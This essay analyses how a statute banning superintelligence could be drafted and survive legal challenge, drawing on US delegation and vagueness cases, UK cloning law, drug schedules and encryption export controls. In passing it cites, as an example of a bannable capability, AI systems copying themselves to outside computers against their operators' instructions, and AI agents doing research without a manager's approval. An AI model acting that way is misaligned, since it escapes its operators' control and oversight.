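Under the US Constitution, Congress can give an agency power to make rules only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court adopted that phrase in 1928 and has struck down delegations to the government for lack of such a principle in only two cases, both in 1935.

*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) is the latest major decision on the test. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission to collect "sufficient" money from phone companies to subsidise service for people who would otherwise go without. The challengers argued that this put no limit on the amount. The Court held, by six votes to three, that "sufficient" set both a minimum and a maximum, because the FCC could raise what the programme needed and no more. The three dissenters would have been much stricter, so a cautious drafter would give an agency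 more guidance than the test requires.

An AI law that let a Secretary ban systems "in the public interest" would invite a legal challenge. The law would be much safer from challenge if it instead let the Secretary ban systems able to carry out listed acts, such as copying themselves to outside computers against their operators' instructions. The Court also expects a law to give more guidance when it delegates more power, so a law that delegates a power as large as banning an industry's main products would need to give more.

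Delegating a decision is more serious when breaking the resulting rule is a crime. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), a couple had been convicted of offences involving a designer drug called Euphoria. No statute mentioned the drug, but the Drug Enforcement Administration had banned it temporarily under a law that let the attorney general list a substance to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". The couple argued that Congress couldn't let an official decide what was a crime without giving more specific guidance than usual. The Court unanimously upheld the convictions. It didn't decide whether criminal cases need more guidance, because this law gave enough either way. The attorney general had to consider the drug's history of abuse, the extent of that abuse and the risk to public health, and had to publish a notice 30 days before the ban.

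For 40 years, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves what an ambiguous term means. If Congress bans "superintelligence" and leaves the word vague, the agency's view of what it covers will carry only as much weight as a judge finds persuasive. But the Court accepted that Congress can expressly authorise an agency to define a term. Congress could therefore leave the definition to the agency by adding words such as "as the Secretary defines it by rule".

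In 2018, the federal firearms agency announced that the statutory definition of "machinegun" covered bump stocks, devices that let a rifle fire rapidly, and told owners to destroy or surrender them. The Supreme Court held in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024) that the definition did not cover them. The agency was interpreting a definition that Congress wrote, rather than using a power to add items to a list.

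British ministers face no equivalent of the intelligible principle, though the courts check that they have stayed within the words of the Act.

### What drug schedules tell a chemist

The Controlled Substances Act, which the DEA used against Euphoria, sorts drugs into five published lists called schedules. Officials decide whether to add a drug under a loose general standard, based on matters such as "potential for abuse". Criminal liability depends on whether the drug is listed, so a chemist can find out whether a compound is illegal by looking up its chemical name, without having to judge its potential for abuse.

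Listing drugs works because a molecule has a fixed structure, so a laboratory can test a powder and match it to a name on the schedule. When chemists began changing one or two atoms to make unlisted drugs, Congress passed a law in 1986 against "substantially similar" substances. That wording brought back some of the uncertainty that listing had removed.

AI models are easier to alter than molecules. An order that listed "Model X" by name would give fair notice, but a developer could train Model X a little further and call it Model Y. The order would also have to cover models derived from Model X, and perhaps specify how to prove that a model was derived from it by comparing the two models' parameters.

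A more serious limit is that an official can list only something that exists. That is acceptable for a ban on selling or running an AI system, as it is for drugs, where one batch of Euphoria harms the people who take it and the government can then stop the next batch. Listing doesn't work for a ban on *building* superintelligence, because the first system built may cause the harm the ban is meant to prevent. The list would have to name things that come earlier, such as training methods or capabilities, as the UK bill's regulations would.

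The drug law also divides the work between experts and officials. Before permanently listing a drug, the attorney general must ask the health secretary for a scientific and medical evaluation. The health secretary's findings on those matters bind the attorney general, who can't list the drug if the secretary recommends against it. An AI law could let an expert panel make binding findings about what a system can do, while a minister decides whether to ban it. The experts would have more influence than the Sanders-Casar board has, but wouldn't have to make a political decision.

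### Slow, captured, secret or political decisions

Agencies can be as slow as legislatures. In 1972, a campaign group asked the US government to move marijuana to a less restrictive schedule, and the dispute lasted until 1994. A statute can set a deadline, but it has little force unless the law also specifies what happens when the agency misses it. Under US merger law, companies can generally complete a deal if the authorities do nothing for 30 days. If an AI licensing law worked the same way, an overworked agency could approve a superintelligence just by missing a deadline. The law should instead treat a missed deadline as a refusal and allow the developer to ask a court to order a decision.

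Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, is a particular risk when private verifiers do the testing. FAI sees competition among verifiers as a strength, because each would build up a public track record. It traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, in which the government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete to meet them. But verifiers may compete for developers' business by being lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that soon collapsed. An AI regulator could assign verifiers to developers and pay them from a common levy, so that developers couldn't choose a lenient one.

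Companies can also capture the standard itself. In September 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups argued in a letter to Senate leaders that the government, not AI companies, should set binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). A law that judges a developer against its own safety framework lets that developer write part of the definition, even if an outsider judges compliance.

Officials may have good reasons for secrecy, since a full account of why a model is dangerous could help somebody misuse it. In an emergency direction under clause 29 of the UK bill, the Home Secretary must tell the company what evidence the decision was based on. But the Home Secretary has to give Parliament reasons only when renewing the direction, so the public might learn nothing for six months. A suspension notice under clause 26 has even fewer safeguards. It has no maximum length and requires no statement to Parliament,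 though the Home Secretary must reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or is likely to.

ControlAI's draft contains no right of appeal against the Home Secretary's decisions. A company could seek judicial review, but the court would normally consider whether the Home Secretary had acted lawfully and rationally, not whether the model was dangerous. British terrorism law is better in this respect, because an organisation banned by the Home Secretary can appeal to a special commission that hears secret evidence, with security-cleared lawyers representing the organisation's interests. In 2007, the commission ordered the removal of an Iranian opposition group from the list of banned organisations, and the group came off it the following year.

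Politics can also affect the timing of a decision. Lau and colleagues recount that Trump called AI safety warnings a "hoax" early in September 2026 and signed a safety accord with AI executives on September 29. A Secretary deciding whether to list a model would have faced very different pressure at the start and end of that month, although the models had hardly changed. A statute can reduce this influence by setting a deadline that runs from a specific event, such as a test result above a stated level, so that the Secretary can't delay until the politics are favorable.

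A clause with these safeguards might read:

> (1) The Secretary may by order list an AI system, and any system derived from it, if the Secretary finds that it has a capability named in the Schedule.
>
> (2) The Secretary must decide whether to list a system within 60 days of receiving a test result that indicates such a capability. Nobody may deploy the system or train it further during that time.
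>
> (3) Before listing a system, the Secretary must obtain the Panel's opinion on its capabilities. The Panel's findings on those capabilities bind the Secretary.
>
> (4) The Secretary must publish the opinion and the reasons for the decision, and may withhold only details that would help someone build or misuse the system.
>
> (5) Anyone affected by the order may appeal to the court, which may decide whether the finding was correct. The order remains in force until the court rules.
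>
> (6) A person who possesses a listed system when the order takes effect commits no offence by securing it and reporting it to the Secretary within seven days.

Subsection (2) works as an automatic interim order, so the Secretary can stop work for two months without proving an emergency. A company with a harmless model would lose those months, which is a serious setback if its competitors keep training. The drafter could soften this by letting the company ask a judge to lift the halt early. Subsection (6) deals with a developer whose lawful model suddenly becomes a banned one.

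The 60 days begin only when the Secretary receives a test result, so a developer could postpone them indefinitely by not testing. The Act would also need to require developers to test every model trained with more than a set amount of compute and to submit the results within days, with a penalty severe enough that hiding a bad result would be worse for the developer than a two-month delay.

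## How definitions in embryo, cloning and encryption law were overtaken

A definition's wording can go out of date no matter who decides what it covers. UK embryo law, US encryption controls and an international rule on hacking tools all contained definitions that seemed sensible to the experts who wrote them. Each failed within about ten years, one of them almost immediately. Repairs took from 19 days to nearly eight years.

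### An embryo without fertilisation

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made it a crime to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence from a new regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). The Act defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete", and treated fertilisation as complete once an egg and sperm had formed a two-cell zygote.

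In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep. They had removed the nucleus from an egg and used an electric pulse to fuse the egg with a cell from another sheep's mammary gland. This technique, called cell nuclear replacement, uses no sperm, so fertilisation never takes place.

The HFEA announced that anyone using the technique on human cells would need a licence, and that it would not license the cloning of babies. Pattinson and Kind (2017), in *Using a moot to develop students' understanding of human cloning*, recount how the Pro-Life Alliance, a campaign group, went to court to argue that the HFEA had no such power. The group opposed cloning and hoped a ruling in its favour would force Parliament to ban the technique altogether.

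The Pro-Life Alliance initially won its case. On 15 November 2001, in *Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle on Behalf of Pro-Life Alliance)* (2001), the High Court held that a cloned embryo was outside the Act because it had not been created by fertilisation. As a result, the HFEA could no longer stop anyone from trying to clone a baby.

The government introduced a bill six days later. According to the explanatory notes to the Department of Health's *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* (2001), each House completed its debates in a single day, and the bill became law on 4 December, 19 days after the ruling.

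The *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* created one offence, which was to implant in a woman a human embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation". The maximum sentence was ten years. Parliament could act so quickly partly because the Act did not restrict research. For the time being, a scientist could still make cloned human embryos in a laboratory without a licence.

The emergency Act also defined its target by how the embryo was created, as the 1990 Act had. If a doctor split a fertilised embryo in two and implanted both halves, the babies would be clones of each other. But both embryos would arguably have come from fertilisation, so the new offence would not apply.

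### How the judges closed the gap

On 18 January 2002, the Court of Appeal reversed the High Court's decision. In *Regina (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health* (2002), it read the words "if it is produced by fertilisation" into the definition, so that fertilisation had to be complete only for embryos made that way. It accepted that this reading was "strained".

The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, reached the same result in March 2003 without adding any words. It used purposive interpretation, in which a court reads a provision in light of what the legislature was trying to achieve. Lord Bingham's reasoning in *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle* (2003) had three main steps:

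- In 1990, Parliament didn't know that anyone could make a human embryo without fertilisation, so it can't have meant to distinguish between embryos by how people made them.
- The phrase "where fertilisation is complete" therefore specified *when* the law began to protect an embryo, rather than which embryos it protected.
- Parliament's purpose was to regulate live human embryos outside the body, and the Act could achieve that purpose only if it covered cloned ones too.

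The first step is the weakest. Progress Educational Trust's *Shoddy judgement from law lords* objects that the government-commissioned Warnock Report had described cell nuclear replacement in 1984. If Parliament knew of the technique and still chose the word "fertilisation", the judges had less reason to apply the definition to embryos created without it. The 1990 Act also banned replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell, which suggests that Parliament had considered at least one form of cloning.

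The Pro-Life Alliance's second argument relied on that ban, but Lord Bingham read its words literally. Cell nuclear replacement starts with an unfertilised egg, which isn't yet an embryo, so the ban didn't apply. Scientists could therefore apply for licences to clone embryos for research. A lawyer advising a laboratory in 2001 would have struggled to predict that the judges would read this provision literally after interpreting the other according to its purpose.

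The ruling also left gaps elsewhere in the Act. The Act banned keeping an embryo for more than 14 days, counting from when "the gametes are mixed", and required consent from the people who provided the gametes (the egg and sperm). Cloning doesn't mix gametes, so on a literal reading the Act set no time limit for a cloned embryo and didn't require consent from the person being cloned. These gaps did little damage because the HFEA could impose equivalent rules as conditions of its licences, a remedy that would not exist under a law without a licensing body.

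### Why a criminal court might refuse

In *Quintavalle*, a campaign group asked the courts what the law was. The Act created crimes, but nobody risked prison because the judges could answer without convicting anyone.

In December 2001, a scientist could have made a cloned embryo without a licence, relying on a recent High Court ruling that such embryos were outside the Act. Fifteen months later, the Lords held that the Act had covered them all along. Because court rulings normally apply to past events as well as future ones, the scientist would technically have committed an offence carrying up to two years in prison.

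A criminal court would have had good reasons not to convict her. Kelly (2024), in *Applying Laws Across Time*, argues that the Lords "recast" the definition rather than interpreting it, treating it as if Parliament had worded it differently. That is unfair to people who relied on the actual words, and only a legislature can change the words for future conduct alone. Criminal courts also traditionally resolve genuine doubt about the scope of an offence in the defendant's favour.

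It also matters whom stretching the statute would help. In 1981, the Lords had to decide whether nurses could lawfully carry out a new kind of abortion under a doctor's supervision, although the Abortion Act 1967 required a doctor to terminate the pregnancy. They held by a bare majority that the nurses had acted lawfully. Kelly calls this recasting as well, but the decision spared a large number of nurses from criminal liability. A court willing to stretch a statute to protect them might well refuse to stretch one to convict the scientist.

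Criminal courts do sometimes extend old words to new facts. In 1997, the Lords held that "bodily harm" in an 1861 Act included psychiatric illness, and upheld the convictions of two men. In 2005, they held that a ban on membership of the Irish Republican Army covered the breakaway Real IRA, which wasn't on the list by name. Kelly attributes the 1997 decision to a change in the meaning of "bodily" as doctors learned more about the brain, but the meaning of "fertilisation" had not changed.

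The same distinction would affect an AI offence. A general word such as "training" can come to include new techniques as engineers' use of it changes, but a specific technical condition is less flexible. California's SB 53, for example, covers only models trained on a broad data set. If a future system learned entirely from its own experiments in a simulated world, its developer could argue that there was no data set. A judge in a civil case might decide that the legislature had plainly meant to include such a system, but a prosecutor would have a much harder time making that argument.

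### Seven years to replace a phrase

In the Progress Educational Trust's *Interpreting the House of Lords decision on cloning*, Emily Jackson, a law lecturer and HFEA member, welcomed the Lords' ruling. But she warned that further scientific progress might strain the Act's words "beyond breaking point" and force Parliament to revise it.

Another dispute soon followed, over embryos made by putting human DNA into animal eggs. According to the Commons Select Committee on Science and Technology, the HFEA could say only that these embryos "potentially" fell within its remit.

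By then the government was already reviewing the Act. According to the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008 Explanatory Notes*, ministers announced the review in January 2004, consulted the public in 2005, published their proposals in December 2006 and produced a draft bill in May 2007. Parliament passed the final version in November 2008, seven years after the High Court ruling. The main changes took effect in October 2009, when the emergency Act of 2001 was no longer needed and ceased to apply.

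The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* removed fertilisation from the basic definition. An embryo is now "a live human embryo", excluding some human-animal mixtures that have their own category. The definition also includes an egg undergoing fertilisation or "any other process capable of resulting in an embryo". A minister can widen the definition by regulation if the science develops further, and can amend other laws to match.

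For pregnancy, the Act defines what is allowed rather than what is banned. A doctor may implant only a "permitted embryo", which broadly must come from an ordinary egg and ordinary sperm and have unaltered DNA. Doctors therefore may not implant an embryo made in a new way until Parliament allows it. In 2015 Parliament allowed a treatment that uses a donor's egg or embryo to prevent inherited mitochondrial disease.

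An AI licensing law could copy the embryo rule by listing the training methods that developers may use without approval. Such a list would be safer than a list of banned methods, because a developer would need approval before using an unlisted method. It would also be far more disruptive than the embryo rule, because AI researchers try new training methods every week, while fertility clinics use a handful of techniques that change slowly.

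### Embryo models

Scientists can now use stem cells, with no egg or sperm, to grow structures that closely resemble early embryos. They use these models to study miscarriage and early development, partly because laboratories can make them in large numbers. In March 2021, researchers at Monash University in Australia reported growing one kind from reprogrammed skin cells.

Australian law already covered the Monash models. The *Prohibition of Human Cloning for Reproduction Act 2002* makes it an offence to create, without a licence, a human embryo by any means other than fertilisation. Its definition of an embryo, which Parliament revised in 2006, includes an entity with a human genome that arises from any process that starts organised development, provided the entity could reach roughly the two-week stage. Australia's licensing committee decided that the models met this definition, so research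 on them needed a licence.

This apparent success for a definition based on what an entity could become meant that a licence requirement designed for embryos now applied to models that many researchers regard as a way to avoid using embryos. The test is also hard to apply. Jackson (2024) points out in *Regulating embryo models in the UK* that nobody knows whether such a model could develop into a person, and that the experiments needed to find out would be unethical. Prosecutors would face much the same problem in proving that an AI system "can" defeat a government.

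The UK's 2008 definition, "embryo means a live human embryo", is circular, so it doesn't settle whether embryo models are embryos. It works when people already agree that something is an embryo. Everyone agreed about cloned embryos in 2003, Jackson writes, but most scientists don't regard the models as embryos, and the HFEA has assumed that they fall outside the Act. There is therefore no statutory limit on how long a British laboratory may grow one. The rule against implanting any embryo that isn't on the permitted list may not apply to models either, because it too covers only embryos.

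The minister's power to widen the definition was meant for this situation, but no minister had used it when Jackson wrote in July 2024. One reason may be that the power doesn't allow lighter rules for the models. Regulations could only declare them to be embryos, and every researcher in the field would then have to apply for a full embryo licence before continuing.

Scientists and ethicists filled part of the gap with a voluntary British code of practice in 2024. In 2025, the International Society for Stem Cell Research revised its guidelines to require oversight of all three-dimensional embryo models, and to forbid implanting one or growing one to the point where it might survive. Universities and journals may enforce such rules, but a private laboratory can ignore them if it doesn't need a university or a journal.

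Some countries avoided the original problem. According to *Variations and voids*, a survey of cloning laws, Spain's 1988 law banned creating human beings by cloning "in any of the variants" or by any other procedure that could produce several identical people. The law predates Dolly, but its drafters didn't need to foresee cell nuclear replacement because they had defined the offence by its result.

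### Forty bits, then 56

For much of the 1990s, the US government restricted exports of strong encryption so that it could read foreign messages. It measured strength mainly by the length of the key, the secret number that unlocks a message. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possibilities as a 40-bit key.

From 1992, US companies could export certain encryption products fairly easily if the keys were no longer than 40 bits. Netscape therefore made one web browser for Americans and a weaker one for everybody else. In August 1995, a French researcher broke a message from the weaker version in eight days, using spare time on computers at his and other institutions. By January 1997, a student at Berkeley needed only three and a half hours to break a 40-bit test message.

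The government responded slowly. From the end of 1996, it let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover the keys. The best-known 56-bit system was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which American banks used. In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke a DES message in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

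The machine could test about 90 billion keys a second, enough to try every 56-bit key in about nine days and every 40-bit key in 12 seconds. Two months after the demonstration showed that 56-bit keys were no longer secure, the White House announced that companies could export 56-bit products without the promise about key recovery.

In January 2000, the Commerce Department allowed companies to export encryption of any key length to most customers, usually after a technical review. Congress had considered several bills to relax the controls but passed none, so the department changed its own regulations. It kept a 56-bit threshold in the control list, but exporting products above it now led to a review or a report far more often than to a refusal.

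A better-drafted limit could have risen automatically. If computers double in speed every 18 months, the limit has to rise by two bits every three years for the longest permitted keys to stay equally hard to break. That schedule would still have required a political decision about how much secrecy foreigners should have, which was the real dispute between the industry and the government. A compute threshold for AI couldn't follow such a simple schedule, because cheaper chips are a reason to raise it and better training methods are a reason to lower it.

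The old limits did damage long after the government dropped them. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using weak "export-grade" keys, which programmers had built in during the 1990s and never removed. Developers would need to be careful about any weakness that an AI law required them to build into their models.

### Intrusion software

Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, about 40 countries coordinate their export controls on weapons and on civilian goods with military uses. In December 2013, they added controls related to "intrusion software" to stop companies from selling surveillance tools to governments that used them against journalists and dissidents.

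The members defined intrusion software by function. It had to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and it also had to either extract or change data, or alter how a program runs so that it executes outside instructions. The controls applied to the systems that create, operate or deliver intrusion software and to the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not to the software itself.

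Unfortunately, security researchers do much the same things as the spies. Suppose an engineer in Texas finds a flaw in a German company's router. To prove the flaw is real, she writes a short program that takes control of the router, and she sends the company a full explanation of how it works. Her explanation could count as knowledge needed to develop intrusion software, so she might have to wait for an export licence before warning the manufacturer. Criminals who found the same flaw could exploit it while she waited.

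The Commerce Department proposed rules to apply the controls in May 2015. Security companies and researchers objected so strongly that the department held the rules back, and the US government returned to Wassenaar to renegotiate. The EU had already put the original wording into force at the end of 2014.

In December 2017, the members agreed to exempt knowledge shared to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. They also limited the controls on tools that operate intrusion software to tools that command and control it, but kept the definition of intrusion software. The United States published its version of the controls in October 2021, almost eight years after the members first agreed on them.

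Clause 5 of the UK's superintelligence bill has the same problem with companies that test their clients' defences, and the drafter could fix it in a similar way, by keeping the broad definition of a hacking skill and exempting specific defensive activities. The exemption would have to be narrower than Wassenaar's, because an email about one flaw helps people fix that flaw, whereas a model that has learned to find flaws can find thousands more.

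### How long the repairs took

| Definition | What exposed the fault | Who repaired it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK embryo, as applied to implanting clones | High Court ruling, November 2001 | Parliament, with an emergency Act | 19 days |
| UK embryo, as applied to cloning research | The same ruling | Appeal judges, by purposive interpretation | 2 months, and 16 for the final ruling |
| UK embryo, the wording itself | The same ruling | Parliament, after a full review | 7 years to pass, nearly 8 to take effect |
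| UK embryo, as applied to stem cell models | Monash research, March 2021 | A minister could, by regulation | Not repaired by July 2024 |
| US 40-bit export limit | Broken message, August 1995 | Officials, by regulation | 16 months for partial relief, over 4 years in full |
| US 56-bit export limit | DES machine, July 1998 | Officials, by regulation | 18 months |
| Intrusion software | Agreed text, December 2013 | Member governments, by consensus | 4 years |

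The delays in embryo law would be longer if measured from the announcement of Dolly, which came nearly five years before the High Court ruling. During that time the government relied on a reading of the Act that no court had tested.

The wording failed in a different way in each field. The UK defined an embryo by how it was made, so the definition missed embryos made by a new method. Faster computers made the encryption limits obsolete. Intrusion software was defined by its function, so the definition covered defenders as well as attackers. Australia's definition of an embryo still applied after the new technique appeared, but it placed some burden on researchers whom its drafters probably never had in mind.

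How long a repair took depended less on the type of wording than on how many people had to agree. Parliament took 19 days to create a single offence that hardly anyone opposed, and seven years to pass a statute that covered hybrids, fertility treatment and the meaning of parenthood. A superintelligence law would probably resemble the second case, since governments and companies disagree about whether to restrict the technology at all.

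### How far the comparison holds for AI

AI definitions are likely to go out of date faster. If training efficiency doubled every year, a compute threshold would be 16 times too high after the four years Wassenaar took, and 128 times too high after the seven Parliament took.

The difficulty of cloning also gave legislators time. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and scientists didn't obtain stem cells from a cloned human embryo until 2013. When the High Court opened a gap in the law in 2001, nobody could have produced a cloned baby before Parliament closed it 19 days later. An AI developer with enough chips could try a newly published training method within days, so even a gap that short might be too long.

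The cases also differ in who has a reason to complain. Software exporters pressed for changes to the encryption limits because the limits cost them sales, and security companies did the same over intrusion software. The Pro-Life Alliance exposed the fault in the embryo definition because it wanted a stricter law. AI companies will tell the government at once if a ban on superintelligence covers too much, but a company that invents a dangerous method the ban misses will be the first to know and will have a strong reason to keep quiet.

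In one respect a drafter today is better placed than Parliament was in 1990. Everyone working on AI expects the methods to change, so the statute can provide for it from the start:

> (1) "Training" includes any process that gives a system a capability or improves one, whether or not anyone knew of that process when Parliament passed this Act.
>
> (2) If a kind of system outside the definitions in this Act appears to have a capability listed in the Schedule, the Secretary of State may by regulations apply any of the duties in this Act to it, with or without changes.
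>
> (3) The regulations take effect immediately but lapse after 60 days unless Parliament approves them. They do not make anyone guilty of an offence for earlier conduct.
>
> (4) A developer that discovers a method of giving a system a listed capability without bringing the system within this Act must inform the Secretary of State within seven days.

Subsection (1) follows the Spanish approach of covering any other procedure that has the same result. Subsection (2) avoids the problem with embryo models by letting the minister require developers of a new kind of system to report it without making them apply for a full licence. Subsection (3) would have protected the scientist who, in December 2001, followed the High Court's ruling.

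Subsection (4) is the hardest to enforce, since an inspector would have to prove that the developer understood what it had found. Protecting and rewarding employees who report such a method would help, because at least some of them would know about it as early as the company did.

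## How precise a criminal ban must be

A minister can widen an outdated definition for future cases, but a criminal court has to apply the law as it stood when the defendant acted. If the wording was unclear, an American court may strike it down, and a British court will probably read it narrowly. A government could therefore lose its first prosecution even if the defendant had built the kind of system the legislature wanted to stop.

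Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for individuals and the "corporate death penalty" for companies, which presumably means dissolving them. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) puts the maximum at 20 years "in some cases", so the introduced bill may reserve the longest sentences for the worst violations.

The sponsors' summary compares this penalty with existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. US law already makes it a crime to knowingly take part in developing an atomic weapon, which it defines, roughly, as a device that uses atomic energy and whose principal purpose is to be a weapon. An engineer on a bomb project would have little doubt that this definition covers the work, but one training a language model might be very unsure whether the model counts as superintelligence.

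The UK bill goes further. Under clause 17 of ControlAI's May draft, anyone who develops, deploys or operates a superintelligence could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day the offence continues. For a company with a turnover of £20 billion, that would be £2 billion plus up to about £2.7 million a day.

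Clause 18 applies the same penalties to automated AI research under clause 14. But the sentencing factors in clause 17, such as the defendant's seniority and efforts to reduce the risk, refer only to offences in Part 2, and clause 14 is in Part 3. On a literal reading, a judge would have guidance for sentencing someone who built a superintelligence but not for sentencing a manager whose AI agents did AI research over a weekend without her approval.

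### Vagueness in American law

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking away anyone's liberty without due process of law. Under the vagueness doctrine, a criminal law breaks this rule and is void if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it gives police, prosecutors and juries so little guidance that they can punish whomever they like.

Arbitrary enforcement is a particular concern for an AI ban because so few companies would be subject to it. Three rivals might have models of about equal ability, and an administration could prosecute only the one it disliked. If the definition were vague, that company would struggle to show that its model was no more illegal than the others.

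The doctrine doesn't require mathematical precision. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), Justice Holmes pointed out that a person's fate in court often depends on whether they judged a matter of degree the same way the jury later does. For example, a motorist has to judge whether a jury would consider their driving "dangerous".

How much uncertainty a court will tolerate depends on the type of law. *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) concerned an Illinois village that required shops to have a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". A shop that sold pipes and rolling papers argued that this was too vague. The Supreme Court upheld the rule and explained what makes the test stricter or more lenient:

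- Business regulation can be less precise, because companies can read the law in advance and ask officials what it means.
- Civil laws can be less precise than criminal ones, because the consequences are usually less severe.
- A mental element can reduce the problem, because someone who knows that their conduct is illegal can't easily complain of a lack of notice.
- A law that threatens free speech or another constitutional right has to be especially clear.

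A ban on superintelligence would regulate sophisticated companies, which favours the government, but the stricter test should apply because the ban carries prison terms. A developer might also argue that publishing a model is speech.

Leaving the mental element out of a criminal law can lead a court to strike it down, especially when experts disagree about what the law covers. In *Colautti v. Franklin* (1979), the US Supreme Court struck down a Pennsylvania law that required doctors to try to save a foetus that was, or might be, viable. A doctor could face prosecution for an honest mistake, even if other doctors might have made the same judgement. AI researchers could disagree just as easily about whether a model is superintelligent.

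### Risks that a court has to imagine

The U.S. Supreme Court's modern decisions on vagueness are especially relevant to laws about what a system "could" do. *Johnson v. United States* (2015) concerned a law that imposed at least 15 years in prison for illegally possessing a gun if the defendant had three earlier convictions for violent felonies. The law counted as violent any felony that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury" to another person.

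Judges applying this law imagined the "ordinary case" of the defendant's earlier crime and decided how risky that was, regardless of what the defendant had done. Samuel Johnson had a conviction for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun, so the courts had to picture a typical owner of such a gun. He might be a collector who keeps it in a cupboard or a robber planning to use it, and no evidence could settle which was typical. After years of inconsistent rulings, the Court found that only "guesswork and intuition" remained and struck the clause down, as SCOTUSblog's *The Court strikes down the ACCA’s residual clause as vague* (2015) recounts.

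Three years later, in *Sessions v. Dimaya*, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a similar clause in immigration law. The government had tried to deport a permanent resident with two burglary convictions, arguing that burglary, by its nature, involves a substantial risk of force. The Court objected, as before, that judges had to imagine an ordinary case of the crime and compare it with an "ill-defined risk threshold".

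Neither decision prevents Congress from punishing people for creating risks. According to the summary of *Johnson*, laws that use phrases such as "substantial risk" are generally constitutional because they concern how risky a person's conduct was on a particular occasion. An AI law should likewise require evidence about the system the defendant actually built.

The Sanders-Casar ban on precursors is vulnerable on this point. Reason reports that the introduced bill defines a precursor characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, lists six of them, and bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays any of the six. To apply "could lead to" without the list, a court would have to imagine a path from today's model to a system that nobody has built, much as judges once imagined the ordinary burglary. The list makes the phrase more definite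 if it is exhaustive rather than a set of examples.

Some of the listed traits are also uncertain, such as the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI used in research. Reason notes that people could dispute whether doubling the pace "greatly" accelerates it. But in their September press release, the sponsors said that current models can already "automate research to build smarter AI". That statement would help a prosecutor argue that developers had notice, though a court would give more weight to the words of the Act.

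Justice Thomas disagreed with the Court's approach in *Johnson v. United States* (2015). He would have left the clause in force and held only that possessing a short-barrelled shotgun was not a violent felony. A court could likewise acquit a developer charged under an AI ban without striking down the definition, but the developer's competitors would still not know whether their own models were legal.

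### What a knowledge requirement can do

A "substantially similar" test for new drugs survived in *McFadden v. United States*, decided the same year that *Johnson* struck down the gun law's clause. Congress had banned unlisted drugs that resemble listed ones, and a man had sold "bath salts", synthetic stimulants that weren't on the federal drug schedules. Justice Thomas (2015) wrote the opinion on what a seller must know.

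The government can prove knowledge in either of two ways, according to Willamette Law Online's *McFadden v. United States* (2015). It can show that the seller knew the substance was illegal, even if the seller didn't know what it was, or that the seller knew the features that made it illegal, such as its chemical structure and effects. The Court sent McFadden's case back because the jury instructions had been too lenient on the prosecution. It also noted that a knowledge requirement makes a law less vague.

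However, people can know all the facts and still misunderstand the law. A chemist may know a molecule's exact structure and honestly believe that it isn't "substantially similar" to a banned one. Under the second method of proof, that belief is no defence. Chief Justice Roberts doubted that this was right and thought a seller should have to know that the substance was controlled.

An AI developer could be in the chemist's position. It might know its model's score on every test and still not know whether the model is superhuman across "a broad range" of domains. A knowledge requirement would protect a developer that didn't know what its model could do, but a fully informed developer still wouldn't know how many domains are enough.

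### Legality in Europe and the UK

The European equivalent is the legality principle. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids a state to convict anyone for something that was not a crime when they did it. The European Court of Human Rights has interpreted this to mean that the law must also define offences clearly enough for people to foresee, with a lawyer's help if necessary, what will make them liable.

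The leading case on business offences is *Cantoni v. France* (1996). Cantoni managed a supermarket that sold products such as aspirin, vitamin C and antiseptics, and the French courts fined him because only pharmacies could sell medicinal products. The law defined medicinal products broadly, and French judges had disagreed about whether some of the items qualified. The European Court found no violation. It reasoned that someone who runs a business can be expected to take special care over its legal risks, and that a lawyer could have told Cantoni he risked prosecution.

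The lawyer for Cantoni, a supermarket manager, could have read earlier judgments about similar products, including a line of decisions from France's highest criminal court. The first company charged under a superintelligence ban could afford much better advice, but its lawyers would have no comparable judgments to read. Its punishment could also be far worse than a fine.

In *R v Rimmington* (2005), the House of Lords applied the principle to public nuisance, an old and loosely defined English offence. Anthony Rimmington had sent hundreds of racist packages to individuals. The Lords heard his appeal together with that of Harry Goldstein, who had posted salt to a friend as a joke about anthrax. The salt leaked, and the sorting office had to evacuate.

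The Lords decided that the offence, though vague, was clear enough if courts kept to its established limits, and they ruled for both defendants. Rimmington's conduct fell outside those limits because he had upset many people one at a time without injuring the public as a whole. Goldstein was not guilty because the prosecution hadn't shown that he knew, or should have known, that the salt would leak.

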